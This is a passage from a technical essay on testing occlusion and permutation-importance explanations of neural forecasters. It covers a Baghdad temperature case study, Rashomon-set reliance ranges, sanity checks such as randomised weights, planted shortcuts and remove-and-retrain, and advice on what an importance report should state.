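The same example also supports using expert knowledge, which halved the number of faulty rankings. A meteorologist's belief that temperatures persist from day to day rests on far more data than one forecaster's test set. Expectations can also catch gross errors quickly. When the analyst in the earlier example inserted zeros before scaling, pressure appeared over 200 times as important as temperature, and anyone who knew about weather would have looked for a mistake. Jacovi and Goldberg's rule is right for measuring faithfulness, but an analyst who took it as a reason to ignore surprising scores would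 miss such errors.

A surprising score can mean that the explanation is wrong, that the forecaster is using something it should not, or that the expert is mistaken, and it takes further checks to find out which. Agreement with the expert is more informative if the expert wrote down a specific prediction beforehand and a competent forecaster could have failed to match it. In the rainfall study by Ghosh and colleagues, the latest day mattered most for all eight networks, as most people would have expected. It would have been much riskier to predict that the Mumbai networks would be sensitive to the last three days and the Delhi networks to only one.

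### The Baghdad temperature study

*MMWSTM-ADRAN+*, by Ahmed and Güneyli (November 2025), relies on both kinds of agreement. Their network forecasts the next day's maximum temperature in Baghdad from the previous 30 days. The daily data cover 2019 to 2024 and come from a provider that blends the output of three global weather models. Ahmed and Güneyli added many calculated inputs, such as rolling averages, departures from the seasonal norm and temperatures smoothed over seven days. They then kept the roughly 30 inputs most strongly correlated with maximum temperature.

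Occlusion meant replacing each input with its median over the test period and recording the rise in RMSE. Replacing yesterday's smoothed maximum or today's smoothed mean temperature raised RMSE the most. Recent extremes of the minimum temperature, the "feels-like" temperature and sea-level pressure also mattered.

As an "independent check", they trained a random forest on the same inputs and calculated its permutation importance. Smoothed and recent temperatures again ranked highest. They concluded that the network was using "the same fundamental signals any reasonable model would" rather than an obscure artefact.

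The occlusion test directly supports the claim that this network relies on smoothed recent temperatures. Its scores are less reliable as measures of how much the network relies on each input. Because the baseline was a median over more than a year, the scores include the effects of the season and of unrealistic input windows. Many inputs are also near-copies of one another, so their exact ranking means little. The paper gives two test errors for the network, 1.42 and 1.28 degrees, without explaining the difference, so it is unclear whether all the results describe the same trained network.

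The forest supports a different claim, that these inputs carry information about tomorrow's temperature. It is better evidence for this than a permutation test on the network would have been, because an odd training run of the network could not have affected it. But choosing inputs by their correlation with temperature favours other measures of temperature, so one of them would probably have come first in any accurate model. The original data also included the phase of the moon, but the correlation filter would almost certainly have removed it, and then neither model could have ranked it highly.

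The claim that the network had not learned an artefact depends on the agreement between the two rankings. The forest never received the network's forecasts, so its scores contain no information about how the network works. By Schupbach's standard, agreement is evidence against an artefact only if the artefact would have made the rankings differ. The agreement therefore helps to rule out an accident of training that made the network rely mainly on an input that is useless to other models, but not a fault in the data that both models share.

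The smoothing is one place where such a fault could occur. Ahmed and Güneyli used a Savitzky–Golay filter, which fits a curve to seven consecutive days. The filter is usually centred, so the smoothed value for today draws on the next three days and gives tomorrow's reading a weight of 6/21, nearly as much as today's 7/21. This would leak part of the answer into the input. They state that the smoothing used only information available up to each day, in which case there was no leak. But a leak would have helped both models, and both would probably have ranked smoothed temperature first, so their agreement would have looked the same.

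Rankings can also match even when a network has an artefact in how it responds to its inputs. The invented network from the section on unrealistic inputs forecasts 2 units too high whenever A and B are far apart. Occlusion ranks its inputs A, B, C, an order a meteorologist would find reasonable. Permutation importance gives the same order for the toy forecaster, a separate model without the fault. The invented network would therefore have passed the Baghdad check despite its deliberate artefact.

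Ahmed and Güneyli also argue that the network's behaviour makes physical sense, which they say gives it "face validity", or plausibility. They plotted how the average forecast changed as they varied one input and left the others at their real values. A higher smoothed maximum yesterday raised the forecast, as expected. An unusually high temperature two days earlier lowered it slightly, which they attributed to a return to normal after a spike. Higher pressure raised the forecast, which they attributed to clear skies. These explanations may be right, but they came after the results. A negative slope for pressure would have been just as easy to explain, since summer heat over Iraq usually comes with low surface pressure.

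Another of their experiments gives better evidence against a leak through the smoothed temperatures. When they removed all the calculated inputs and used only the raw variables, the error rose by about 0.2 to 0.3 degrees, and the network still outperformed the other networks in the study. Such a leak could not explain that accuracy. Unlike the comparison with the forest, this experiment would probably have given a much worse result if the network had depended on the leak.

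The agreement between the network and the forest adds little evidence for the conclusion, though the conclusion may well be true. Temperatures in a hot, dry city often persist from one day to the next, and none of the published results suggests a specific artefact.

### Equally good models that use different inputs

A second toy model shows what can happen when analysts compare importance scores across models. Its rule is

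forecast = 0.9A + 0.2C

The second model's forecast differs from the toy forecaster's by 0.3 × (A − B), which has a variance of only 0.018 because A and B are similar. Its test error is therefore 0.518, compared with 0.500 for the toy forecaster. With 100 independent test windows, this difference would be about the size of its sampling error, so an analyst could easily choose either model.

| Input | Occlusion, toy forecaster | Occlusion, second model | Permutation, toy forecaster | Permutation, second model |
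|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.36 | 0.756 | 0.72 | 1.566 |
| B | 0.09 | 0 | 0.18 | 0 |
| C | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

Both methods rank B second in the toy forecaster and show that the second model ignores it. All four sets of scores correctly reflect what each model relies on, but an analyst with only one of the models might draw the wrong conclusion about whether smoothed temperature is useful for forecasting.

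Suppose the analyst followed the Baghdad design, using occlusion on the toy forecaster and permutation importance on the second model. The two rankings would be A, B, C and A, C, B, with a rank correlation of 0.5. They would differ even though neither explanation is faulty.

Jacovi and Goldberg describe an assumption behind some tests of faithfulness, that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. Under this assumption, an explanation method that treats such models differently would be unfaithful. The two toy models come close to this case, since their forecasts have a correlation of 0.99. But their scores differ because the models respond differently to A. If a fault made A read 3 units too high, the first forecast would rise by 1.8 and the second by 2.7.

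Correlated inputs produce such substitutes in larger models too. *From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches* (2026) describes a search for the best models that use only ten of 1,000 simulated inputs. Neighbouring inputs could replace each other. In the 1,000 best models the search saved, input 599 appeared in place of input 600, and the two had similar importance scores.

Networks with the same inputs and the same error can still differ. *Same Error, Different Function* (2026) examines this in forecasts of financial volatility. It keeps the data and the training objective fixed and varies how the networks are trained. In *Temporal Predictive Multiplicity*, Albini, Mishra and colleagues (2026) trained 19 types of neural forecaster on 11 datasets, with ten random seeds and several settings for each. They compared the forecasts of all models whose validation error was within 5 per cent of the best.

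Of 173 such models for the price of Bitcoin, 75 predicted a rise over the following week and 98 a fall. On average across the datasets, the models disagreed on direction at 80 per cent of forecast steps. That figure is high partly because the sets of models were large and a step counted if even one model differed from the rest. Typically, about 20 per cent of the models differed from the majority. Albini and colleagues did not measure reliance on inputs, but models that make opposite forecasts from the same window cannot all be using it in the same way.

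### Model class reliance

One response is to study all the good models together. Breiman called the existence of many different models with similar accuracy the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four witnesses give different accounts of the same event. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* turns the idea into a measure of importance:

1. Choose a class of models, such as all linear models with certain inputs.
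2. Choose a reference model and a tolerance. The models in the class whose error exceeds the reference model's by no more than the tolerance form the Rashomon set.
3. For each model in the set, calculate its reliance on an input, which is the error after shuffling divided by the error before. A value of 1 means no reliance, and 2 means that shuffling doubles the error.
4. Report the lowest and highest values. This range is the model class reliance.

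If an input's highest importance value among the good models in a class is low, none of them relies much on it, and analysts can drop it with little loss of accuracy. If its lowest value is high, all of them rely on it heavily. If the range is wide, how important the input looks depends on which model is chosen.

For the toy data, we consider all linear models of A, B and C whose error is at most 0.525, which is 5 per cent above the best model's error. The table uses the rise in error, as elsewhere, instead of the ratio.

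| Inputs shuffled | Toy forecaster | Lowest in the set | Highest in the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.72 | 0.14 | 1.75 |
| B | 0.18 | −0.01 | 0.81 |
| C | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| A and B together | 1.55 | 1.27 | 1.83 |

Some good models barely use B, and others rely on it more than the toy forecaster relies on A. But every good model relies heavily on temperature in some form. An analyst who had only the separate ranges for A and B could not tell this, because both ranges extend to low values. *Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) instead records each good model's reliance on all the inputs together, as a point in a cloud. The cloud for the toy data would show that models with a low score for A have a high score for B.

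Correlated inputs widen the ranges, as A and B do here. Fisher and colleagues therefore also define a version based on conditional importance. Its range for A is 0.05 to 0.22, far narrower than with ordinary shuffling.

Fisher and colleagues applied model class reliance to COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. They could not inspect COMPAS, so they studied models that predicted its scores for 3,373 defendants in Florida. The tolerance was about 10 per cent of the error. Shuffling race and sex together multiplied the error of the good models by between 1.00 and 1.56. Shuffling age, number of previous offences and whether the charge was a felony together multiplied it by between 1.77 and 3.61. They concluded that race and sex had at most a modest role in the scores, including any influence through related variables missing from the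 data.

This conclusion assumes that at least one good model in the class relied on race and sex as much as COMPAS did. The assumption is weaker than treating one fitted model as a copy of COMPAS, but the data cannot confirm it. The Baghdad study made no comparable argument for using the forest's reliance as a guide to the network's. The forest's reliance is only one point in the range, and the network's could be anywhere else in it.

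The range depends on the class of models and the tolerance, which the analyst chooses, and on the data, since a new sample can change which models qualify as good. *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) notes that earlier methods do not guarantee stable results when the data change slightly, and proposes one designed to be stable. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (2025) extends the approach to important variables that nobody measured.

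Computation is the main obstacle for neural forecasters. Fisher and colleagues could calculate the range for linear models and some flexible regressions, but left neural networks as an open problem. For small decision trees, researchers can list every good model. *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (2022) did this for four datasets, and also estimated the range from samples of 1, 5 and 25 per cent of the trees, which takes less computation.

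*SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) measured how much an analyst misses by studying only the best tree. It compared the importance rankings from the best tree and from the best 100 trees with the ranking from 10,000 good trees. The table gives Kendall's tau, another rank correlation, for three of the datasets.

| Dataset | Best tree only | Best 100 trees |
|---|---|---|
| diabetes | 0.71 | 0.89 |
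| anneal | 0.02 | 0.59 |
| bank | −0.22 | 0.64 |

On the "anneal" data, the best tree identified most of the top five inputs, so the rankings differed mainly in order. On the "bank" data, even the top five differed considerably.

An analyst can approximate the same approach for a neural forecaster by training several types of network from different seeds, keeping those close to the best validation error, and reporting each input's lowest and highest importance. Apart from sampling error, the reported range can only understate the full range, because training may miss the good networks that rely least or most on an input. A wide range is therefore clear evidence that the ranking depends on the choice of network, but a narrow one may only mean that the networks were too alike.

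## Tests that could show an explanation to be wrong

A test is worth running if a wrong explanation would probably fail it. Comparing occlusion with permutation importance is a weak test because the two methods share many possible faults. The tests below are ordered roughly by how much computation they need, from randomising a trained network's weights to training dozens of new networks. Benchmarks and deletion tests follow, which researchers use mainly to evaluate explanation methods.

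Analysts should decide what counts as failure before they see any results, because almost any score is easy to explain afterwards. Iyer (2026) did this for six of the eight checks in *Auditing World-Model Explanations in Retail Forecasting*, an audit of sales forecasters.

### Randomised weights and targets

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), by Adebayo and colleagues, tests whether an explanation depends on what the model learned. The analyst replaces the trained weights with random ones in all layers at once, cumulatively from one end of the network to the other, or in only one layer at a time. The explanation fails if the ranking of inputs hardly changes. According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), some popular methods for images failed this test despite doing well on other measures.

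Occlusion and permutation importance run the model, so they rarely fail outright when its weights are randomized. A network with random weights has no accuracy to lose, so the analyst should measure the shift in the forecast rather than the rise in error, and preferably average it over many windows. Suppose that in one window A is 0.2, B is 0.3 and C is −2.5. Occlusion with the mean shifts the toy forecast by 0.12, 0.09 and −0.50. If the weights are changed to 0.2, 0.6 and 0.3, the shifts are 0.04, 0.18 and −0.75. C ranks first both times because the pressure is so unusual in that window.

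Iyer had a similar problem. That audit explains a forecast by its "lift", the forecast under the planned prices and promotions minus the forecast with nothing planned, which amounts to occlusion with "nothing planned" as the baseline. Even with every part of the network randomised, the lifts had a rank correlation of 0.44 to 0.70 with the originals, partly because items that sell more have larger lifts under almost any weights. The check failed some correctly trained networks and passed some deliberately broken ones, so Iyer stopped treating it as evidence.

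Passing the weight-randomisation test is only weak evidence that an explanation is right. *GeoXplain* (2026) ran the test on the weather model Aurora, for three regions and five random seeds, and describes passing as necessary but not enough to establish scientific validity. If a network responds oddly to unrealistic windows, its importance scores will usually still pass, because randomising the weights removes the odd response and so changes the scores.

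The companion test shuffles the targets and trains a new network on them. The inputs now contain no information about the target, so their importance scores on new data should be close to zero. If an input still gets a high score, the scoring is biased. The test takes one training run and has a similar limitation, since the new network may not share the original's faults.

### An added noise input and an added copy

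To run a negative control, the analyst adds a noise input unrelated to everything else, retrains the forecaster and scores all the inputs. If a real input scores no higher than the noise, its score is not evidence that the forecaster relies on it. The noise should be about as smooth as the real series, because a network may treat a slowly drifting series differently from one that jumps every hour. Several noise inputs are better than one, since one alone may score low by luck.

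This test cannot detect inflated scores for correlated inputs. Shuffling independent noise creates no unusual combinations of inputs, so the noise scores near zero even if the network extrapolates erratically when two correlated temperatures differ sharply.

Adding a copy of a strong input and retraining the model tests how the scores handle duplicates. The copy adds no information, so the two inputs shuffled together should score about as much as the original did alone. A large difference means that the score depends on how training used the duplicates. When the two are shuffled separately, each will usually score much less than the original did, which is a reason not to dismiss other correlated inputs because of their low scores. However, an exact copy is an extreme case, and the test does not show which of the real inputs are near-copies.

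### More seeds and more test periods

A ranking can be tested by scoring the same forecaster on another test period, which requires no training, or by scoring networks trained from other seeds, which requires one training run each. The ranking fails if its order changes, or if the gap between two inputs' scores is smaller than the variation between periods or seeds. Iyer required an average rank correlation of at least 0.7 between seeds.

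Networks can also agree when they are all wrong. In one of Iyer's simulations, three networks trained on the same biased data with different seeds passed this check, even though all of them overstated the effect of promotions by a third or more.

### A planted shortcut

A positive control uses a signal that the analyst has put in the data. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) planted artificial tokens that predicted the label in the training data of text classifiers, then tested whether explanations ranked those tokens highest. Before scoring any explanation, it required evidence that the model used the shortcut:

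1. The new model should be close to 100 per cent accurate on wholly artificial test cases.
2. A model trained on the original data should do no better than chance on the same cases.

To test an explanation of a neural forecaster, the analyst could add a marker to a tenth of the training windows and raise the outcome that follows each one by a fixed amount. Adding the marker to a new window should then raise the network's forecast by about that amount, but should not affect the forecast of a network trained on unmarked data. If both checks hold and the explanation still ranks the marker low, the explanation is wrong.

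The check for use is itself a form of occlusion, so occlusion with "no marker" as the baseline is almost certain to pass. The test is more informative about permutation importance, occlusion with other baselines, or scores for blocks of hours.

*Which Modality Decides?* (2026) also kept only cases in which the model followed the shortcut. Its classifiers combined images with text, and adding a marker to the image raised the image's average share of the attribution from 40 to 75 per cent. The method flagged every image shortcut but only 74 per cent of the text shortcuts, so its results on one kind of shortcut did not carry over fully to the other.

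*Hide and Seek* (2026) trained a series of classifiers, each with a coloured block planted in a larger share of its training images. The more a classifier relies on the block, the lower its accuracy on clean images should be, and the lower the scores of the real content. Accuracy and scores had correlations of 0.85 and 0.82 on two datasets. A method is less likely to pass this version by luck, because its scores have to follow a series of changes.

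All these results describe the newly trained models, not the original one. Planted signals also tend to be strong and isolated, so they are easier to find than the patterns in most real series.

### Retraining without the input, and remove-and-retrain

Retraining importance tests the claim that an input adds information, and the claim fails if networks trained without the input are just as accurate. Both versions need several seeds, because the difference in accuracy may be small. Testing six inputs with five seeds each takes 35 networks, including five trained with every input. The result cannot refute a claim that the original network relies on an input, because that claim is not about the retrained networks.

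*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced remove-and-retrain, or ROAR, which tests a whole ranking:

1. Remove the highest-ranked inputs, say the top 10 per cent, from both the training and test data.
2. Train a new network on what remains and measure its accuracy.
3. Repeat with larger percentages.
4. Do the same for a random ranking.

The ranking fails if accuracy falls no faster than under the random ranking. Retraining ensures that the network has already seen windows altered in the same way. The original study trained five networks for every method and percentage. Doing the same for five percentages and three rankings (occlusion, permutation and random) takes 75 networks.

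ROAR can miss the importance of duplicated features, because accuracy may not fall until every copy is removed. A better ROAR score also does not always mean a more informative explanation. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found that processing the importance maps of image classifiers without using the model or the data often improved the score, even though such processing cannot add information about the model. They traced this to a bias towards blurry maps.

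Forecasters probably have the same problem. If an analyst removes scattered hours of temperature, the new network can recover most of each missing value from the hours on either side. Removing an unbroken block of the same total length harms the forecasts more. Smoothing the scores over time would favour unbroken blocks, so it could improve the test result without making the scores more accurate.

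### Benchmarks with known answers

With simulated data, researchers can plant a signal and check whether an explanation finds it. Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, built 70 such datasets for classification, each with 50 variables and 50 time steps. They added a constant to certain readings in one class and subtracted it in the other. They tested occlusion and permutation, among other methods, on several types of network.

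The methods often found the right time steps but marked nearly every variable at those steps as important. The type of network affected the results more than the choice of method did. Ismail and colleagues also masked the top-ranked readings with draws from the distribution that had generated the data, which avoided unrealistic values. The methods whose top-ranked readings reduced accuracy fastest when masked usually had the lowest precision (the share of marked readings that were informative) and recall (the share of informative readings that they marked). Low recall may not be a fault in the method, since a network may need only a few of the informative readings, but low precision is harder to explain without one.

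Researchers have usually written their own code for such tests. *xaitimesynth* (Baer, March 2026) introduced a software package that adds a short pattern to a background series and records its position. One example has 200 training series and 50 test series, each 100 steps long. Series in one class contain a smooth pulse, and those in the other contain a burst of oscillation, each lasting 30 steps. The package is for classification, and the paper gives no scores for occlusion or any other method.

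A forecasting benchmark followed in July 2026, in the paper by Zheng and colleagues that introduced IB-Forecast. Each window has 96 past steps of four variables, and the task is to predict the next 24. About half of the variables in each window contain an event that changes their future, and there are three versions:

- In "pulse", the event is a bump lasting six steps.
- In "decoy", the window also contains a weaker, noisier copy of the bump. The copy helps to predict the future, but the answer key leaves it out.
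- In "trend", the event is a ramp lasting 24 steps.

As a negative control, every window also contains irregular waves that have no effect on the future. The table gives the AUROC, the probability that a reading from the event scores above a reading from elsewhere. Occlusion and the plain gradient explain IB-Forecast. PatchDecomp is a separate forecaster that adds up contributions from short blocks of the window.

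| Explanation | Pulse | Decoy | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| IB-Forecast's own gates | 0.912 | 0.878 | 0.689 |
| PatchDecomp's own contributions | 0.900 | 0.815 | 0.554 |
| Occlusion | 0.891 | 0.827 | 0.650 |
| Plain gradient | 0.846 | 0.769 | 0.602 |
| Random scores | 0.492 | 0.502 | 0.501 |

In all three versions of the benchmark, occlusion was the best of the methods that explain a trained network. The benchmark did not include permutation importance. Occlusion had much more trouble with the ramp than with the bump, partly because the answer key counts all 24 readings in the ramp as important. The future depends on how far the ramp rises, and a network can work that out without all 24.

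The decoy results show that a model does not necessarily use the signal, even when we know where the signal is. Zheng and colleagues attribute PatchDecomp's lower score to the forecaster's use of the decoy. If that is right, a faithful explanation of PatchDecomp should mark the decoy, which lowers its score because the answer key excludes the decoy. With a weaker penalty on open gates, IB-Forecast also selected the decoy, and its AUROC fell to between 0.09 and 0.36. The gates still showed which blocks the network used, but the network was using blocks that the answer key excluded.

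The second toy model from the previous section, 0.9A + 0.2C, is a simpler case because it doesn't use B. The rule behind the data uses A, B and C, so a benchmark would list all three as correct and mark a faithful explanation wrong for scoring B at zero.

High accuracy does not show that a network uses the planted pattern. Baer notes that the network may have found an accidental difference between the classes. For example, if rescaling shrinks the background more in one class than in the other, the network could tell them apart without the planted pattern. Benchmarks therefore need a check that the network uses the pattern, just as planted shortcuts do.

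### Faults planted in a sales forecaster

Iyer's audit, published in November 2026, used both simulated data with known effects and deliberately broken models. The data covered 18 shops and 20 items over 260 weeks, with fixed effects for price cuts, promotions and displays. Iyer tested a neural "world model", which carries an internal state forward through the planned weeks, and LightGBM, which is made of decision trees.

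Some of the models were trained on shuffled prices, so they could not learn the effect of price. They still passed a check that compared their forecasts for promoted weeks with sales, but they gave promotions about twice their true effect, because promotions usually coincide with price cuts. A second check tested whether deeper price cuts raise the forecast, and these models failed it in 27 to 50 per cent of cases. It also wrongly flagged LightGBM models trained on the real prices, because their stepped response sometimes lowers the forecast slightly.

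In another simulation, merchants planned more promotions for weeks when demand was already high. The world model overstated the total effect of the plans by 33 to 40 per cent, and LightGBM overstated it by 26 per cent. Both models had learned the same bias from the data, and their lifts had a rank correlation of 0.75, enough to pass the check of agreement with a second model.

The world model's lifts still ranked the weeks well. Keeping the half of the planned weeks with the largest lifts captured over 99 per cent of the benefit of the best possible choice. But the errors in the sizes of the lifts added up to 44 to 48 per cent of the true total. A ranking can therefore pass a test even when the scores behind it are too inaccurate for deciding how much stock to order.

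These are errors in what the model has learned about the world, and an explanation can still be faithful to a model that contains them. If a model has learned too large an effect for promotions, the lift correctly measures its exaggerated response. Finding the error takes evidence from outside the model. For lasting changes in the regular price, Iyer compared shops that changed their prices with similar shops that did not. Only this comparison exposed that the response given by the world model was about five to six times the true one.

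The number of checks a model passed was also almost unrelated to its forecast error, with a rank correlation of 0.02 across 703 model configurations on real data.

### Deletion and insertion tests

Deletion and insertion tests do not require retraining the model. In a deletion test, the analyst replaces inputs from most to least important and records how far the forecast moves. In an insertion test, the analyst starts with every input in the window replaced, restores the inputs in the same order, and records how quickly the original forecast returns. A ranking fails if it does no better than a random order.

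Kechyn (2026), in *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?*, ran both tests in September 2026 on a network that forecasts grocery sales 16 days ahead from the previous 90 days. The tests used 30 of the network's 174,685 series, chosen at random. The table gives the gap between the importance order and a random order. A positive gap favours the importance order.

| Test | Average gap | Standard deviation between series | p-value |
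|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.217 | 0.24 | 0.00003 |
| Insertion | 0.271 | 0.44 | 0.003 |

The average gaps are clearly above zero, and they stayed so when Kechyn drew the reference data for the scores with five different seeds. But the gaps varied greatly between series. If they were roughly normally distributed, the importance order would do worse than a random one for about 18 per cent of series in the deletion test and 27 per cent in the insertion test. A manager who orders stock for one item therefore cannot assume that the explanation for that item is as good as the average. Kechyn limits the claim to the population of series.

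The study also recommends a method it does not seem to have tested, which is to restore whole groups of inputs, such as promotions, in a fixed sequence and record each change in the forecast. The ranking in the tests appears to come from a gradient-based version of SHAP that scores single readings. The results therefore give only indirect support to the group scores, which also depend on the sequence and the baseline.

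Deletion tests favour explanations built by deletion, such as occlusion. If both use the same baseline, the test starts as occlusion does, by replacing an input with its baseline value and measuring how much the forecast changes. The input that occlusion ranks first therefore always gives the largest change at the first step. A bad baseline would distort the ranking and the test in the same way.

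Kim and Park (2026), in *GroupSegment-SHAP*, used mean replacement both to calculate their scores and to test them. On the ETTm1 electricity data, their method had the best deletion result of six, at 26.5 against 24.4 for the runner-up. The other methods also used mean replacement, so the comparison was fair in that respect, but a method built on conditional replacement would have been at a disadvantage. For their simulated benchmark, they planted patterns with the same structure as their explanations, and they acknowledge that this may have favoured their method.

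An explanation method that optimizes nearly the same criterion as the test has an advantage, but it does not always score best. Zheng and colleagues included two methods that search for the best mask under such a criterion, and describe them as near-oracles by construction. Both did worse than occlusion on all three datasets. Still, a deletion test is more convincing if it replaces inputs differently from the explanation. For example, if the explanation used random draws, the test could use a seasonal mean.

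### When tests of faithfulness conflict

An explanation can pass one test of faithfulness and fail another. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, published in November, examine three common criteria:

- **Comprehensiveness** asks whether removing the selected inputs weakens the prediction.
- **Sufficiency** asks whether the selected inputs alone preserve it.
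- **Infidelity** measures how badly the scores predict the size of the change when inputs are altered.

They prove that any two of these can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. For example, suppose a network gives a flood a probability of 0.8 if at least one of two river sensors reads high, and adds 0.2 if a rain gauge also reads high. All three read high today, so the forecast is 1. One explanation names the first river sensor and another names the rain gauge.

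| Explanation | Forecast with only this input | Forecast without this input |
|---|---|---|
| First river sensor | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Rain gauge | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The two tests rank the inputs differently, and both results are correct. A river sensor scores higher on sufficiency because it preserves most of the forecast on its own, while the rain gauge scores higher on comprehensiveness because removing it lowers the forecast and removing one river sensor does not.

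Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the right criterion depends on the claim being made. An analyst who says the forecast depends on an input needs comprehensiveness, while one who says a few inputs are enough to produce the forecast needs sufficiency. Their scheme covers tests that change a fixed model's inputs, so it leaves out ROAR. They also assume that a higher output means more support for the prediction, which suits a flood probability but not a temperature, where the analyst has to decide whether to count both increases and decreases.

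This is a sensible way to choose a test, but an analyst could also use it to excuse a bad explanation by picking the claim after seeing which test the explanation passed. Stating the claim before running the tests avoids this.

### A worked audit of the toy forecaster

Suppose an analyst has the toy forecaster's permutation scores of 0.72 for A, 0.18 for B and 0.08 for C, and claims first that the forecaster relies on the inputs in the order A, B, C, and second that B is more worth collecting than C. The audit uses 1,000 training windows and 1,000 test windows, and refits the weights by least squares when a test requires training. The table gives calculated average results.

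| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Weights changed to 0.2, 0.6 and 0.3 | Mean squared shifts of 0.08, 0.72 and 0.18 |
| Targets shuffled | 0.011 for A and B, 0 for C |
| Noise input added | Noise typically within about 0.001 of zero |
| Copy of A added | 0.18 for each copy, 0.72 for both together |
| Refitted on fresh data | A almost always first, B above C in about 96 per cent of fits |
| Marker planted in a tenth of windows, raising the outcome by 2 | Marker scores 0.72 by permutation and 0.40 by occlusion with 0 |
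| Retrained without A, B or C | Error rises by 0.068, 0.017 or 0.040 |

The claim about reliance passes these tests. The scores change with the weights, all three are far above the noise, and their order is fairly stable. The marker's scores equal those given by the formulas for additive forecasters. With shuffled targets, A and B still score slightly above zero because their fitted weights tend to cancel, as in the example from Ewald and colleagues. This bias is much too small to explain their scores with the unshuffled targets.

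Adding an identical copy of A can remove its lead over B. Least squares can split the weight of 0.6 between the two identical inputs in any way, and the solution with the smallest weights gives each 0.3. Each copy then scores exactly as much as B, although temperature matters as much as before.

The retraining results count against the claim that B is more worth collecting than C, since dropping C reduces accuracy by more than twice as much as dropping B. With 1,000 test windows, the rise of 0.017 for B has a standard error of about 0.006, so the test can detect it. With 100 windows, the standard error would be about 0.019, which is larger than the rise.

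Under ROAR, removing A raises the error to 0.568. Removing B next raises it to 1.274, while removing C instead raises it only to 0.608, so the order A, B, C scores better than A, C, B. This is compatible with the earlier result, though it seems to be the opposite, because B is nearly useless while A is available and very valuable once A is removed. The retraining scores are the ones to use when choosing a single sensor to drop.

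The same audit might not detect the fault in the hypothetical network that forecasts 2 units too high when A and B are far apart. Retraining without an input would probably miss the fault, because the new networks might not have it. Retraining with other seeds would reveal the fault if it arose by chance in training, because B would then score about 0.18 in most networks instead of 1.54.

A deletion test reveals the problem only if the analyst looks at the whole curve. Replacing A with its mean raises this network's error by 1.07, but replacing B as well reduces the rise to 0.76, because the two values no longer clash. The order A, B, C still beats a random order when averaged over all the steps, so the analyst would miss the problem by looking only at the average.

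### What a report should state

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use importance scores. It includes the result of at least one randomisation test, a measure of faithfulness and a measure of stability. For occlusion and permutation importance, a short report should state at least:

- the removal rule, including the baseline value or the windows between which values were exchanged, and whether this happened before or after scaling
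- the units of the score, such as degrees of forecast shift or rise in mean squared error, along with the original error
- the number of training seeds, shuffles and test periods, and the variation across each
- the dependence among inputs, including any groups and how often the altered windows were unrealistic
- the claim, which may concern reliance, information or cause, and the result that would have counted against it

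For the toy forecaster, this takes one paragraph:

The claim is that this forecaster relies most on input A, then B, then C. A different order in most refits would have counted against it. Each input's score is the rise in mean squared error, from 0.50, when that scaled input is shuffled across all 1,000 test windows, averaged over ten shuffles. A scores 0.72, B 0.18 and C 0.08. Refitting on new data changes these scores by about 0.11, 0.06 and 0.01, respectively. The scores come from one test period. A and B have a correlation of 0.9, so shuffling only one of them gives about a third of windows a mismatch between A and B that is very rare in real data. Shuffled together, A and B score 1.55.
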